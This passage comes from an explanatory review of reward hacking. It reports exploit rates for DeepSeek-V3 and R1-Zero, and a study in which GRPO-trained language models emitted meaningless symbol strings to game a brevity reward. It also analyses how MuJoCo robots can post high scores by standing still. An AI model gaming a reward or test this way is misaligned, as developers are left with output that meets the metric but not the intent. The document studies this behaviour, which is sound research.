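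*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer a general effect of scale from such results because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It considers a comparison of two related models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) suggestive of a link between reinforcement learning and exploitation. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, had one of 13.9%.

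### Evolution strategies and language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared reward hacking under an evolution strategy and GRPO, a policy-gradient method widely used for language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions briefly, rewarding only brevity, with four runs per setting. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or 0.01, but not at two higher settings. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without such a penalty, and earned about as much reward as the GRPO runs that did not hack. Two replies measured side effects instead of reward hacking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that an evolution strategy came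 close to GRPO's accuracy on mathematics and reasoning but lost more of the model's earlier abilities. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence and found that the evolution strategy changed the weights about 90 to 110 times as much as GRPO did. The model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 percentage points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, it rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. The evidence that evolution strategies hack rewards less in language models therefore comes from one task and one model.

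### How a score can hide a motionless robot

Researchers often compare methods by how many episodes each needs to reach a threshold score. Mania and colleagues took most of their thresholds from earlier work, but for Humanoid they chose 6,000 points over 2,500 and 5,280 because of the upright bonus. The last column below gives the slowest average speed at which a robot could reach each threshold if it collected the full bonus and had no penalties for motion.

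| Robot | Threshold | Return for standing still | Slowest average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,120 | about 1,000 | 2.1 m/s |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | about 0 | 3.4 m/s |
| Walker2D | 4,390 | about 1,000 | 3.4 m/s |
| Ant | 3,580 | about 1,000 | 2.6 m/s |
| Humanoid | 2,500 | about 5,000 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 5,280 | about 5,000 | 0.2 m/s |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | about 5,000 | 0.8 m/s |

A Humanoid could pass the lowest threshold by standing for a little over half the episode and then falling. The other robots' thresholds all require fast movement, so only Humanoid has this weakness, because of its large bonus.

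Average scores can be just as hard to interpret. When Mania and colleagues compared five methods on Walker2D after a million time steps, PPO reached about 3,500 points, but the other four reached only about 800 to 1,000, close to the return for standing still. Those robots may have stood still or lurched forward and fallen. On Ant, after ten million steps, DDPG scored about 200 and TRPO about 0, both less than a motionless Ant would have scored.

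Reporting the distance travelled and the number of steps before a fall would distinguish standing, stumbling and walking. Researchers who also care about effort can report the return without the bonus:

return without bonus = return − b × number of steps that earned the bonus

If a paper gives only the return, subtracting the largest possible bonus, b × H, gives a lower bound on what the robot earned from movement. The MuJoCo Humanoids that Pagliuca and colleagues trained with OpenAI-ES averaged 5,661 points. The bonus could account for at most 5,000 of these, so they earned an average of at least 661 points from movement, equivalent to about half a metre per second over a full episode. For a score below 5,000, the bound is negative, so we can't use it to tell whether the robot walked.

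Average scores can also hide differences between runs. If half the Walkers in the three-policy example stand and half walk, their average score is 1,750, which no robot scored. Small samples can miss the failures altogether. ARS succeeded on about 70% of seeds for most robots, so a test with three seeds would show no failures about a third of the time.

Comparisons between algorithms also depend on the rewards used in training. Mania and colleagues trained ARS without the upright bonus but took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, which presumably used the default rewards. Removing the bonus was reasonable if each method should train on rewards that suit it, as Pagliuca and colleagues recommend. The results show how well ARS can do with a suitable training reward, but not that it would beat the other methods if all of them trained with the bonus.

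Older rankings based only on default returns are most trustworthy for Gymnasium's HalfCheetah, which has no upright bonus. For Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, scores well above 1,000 show that the robots moved, but scores near or below 1,000 are not a reliable basis for ranking methods by how well they walk. The same is true of Humanoid scores up to about 5,000, and even a score of 6,000 guarantees only a slow walk.
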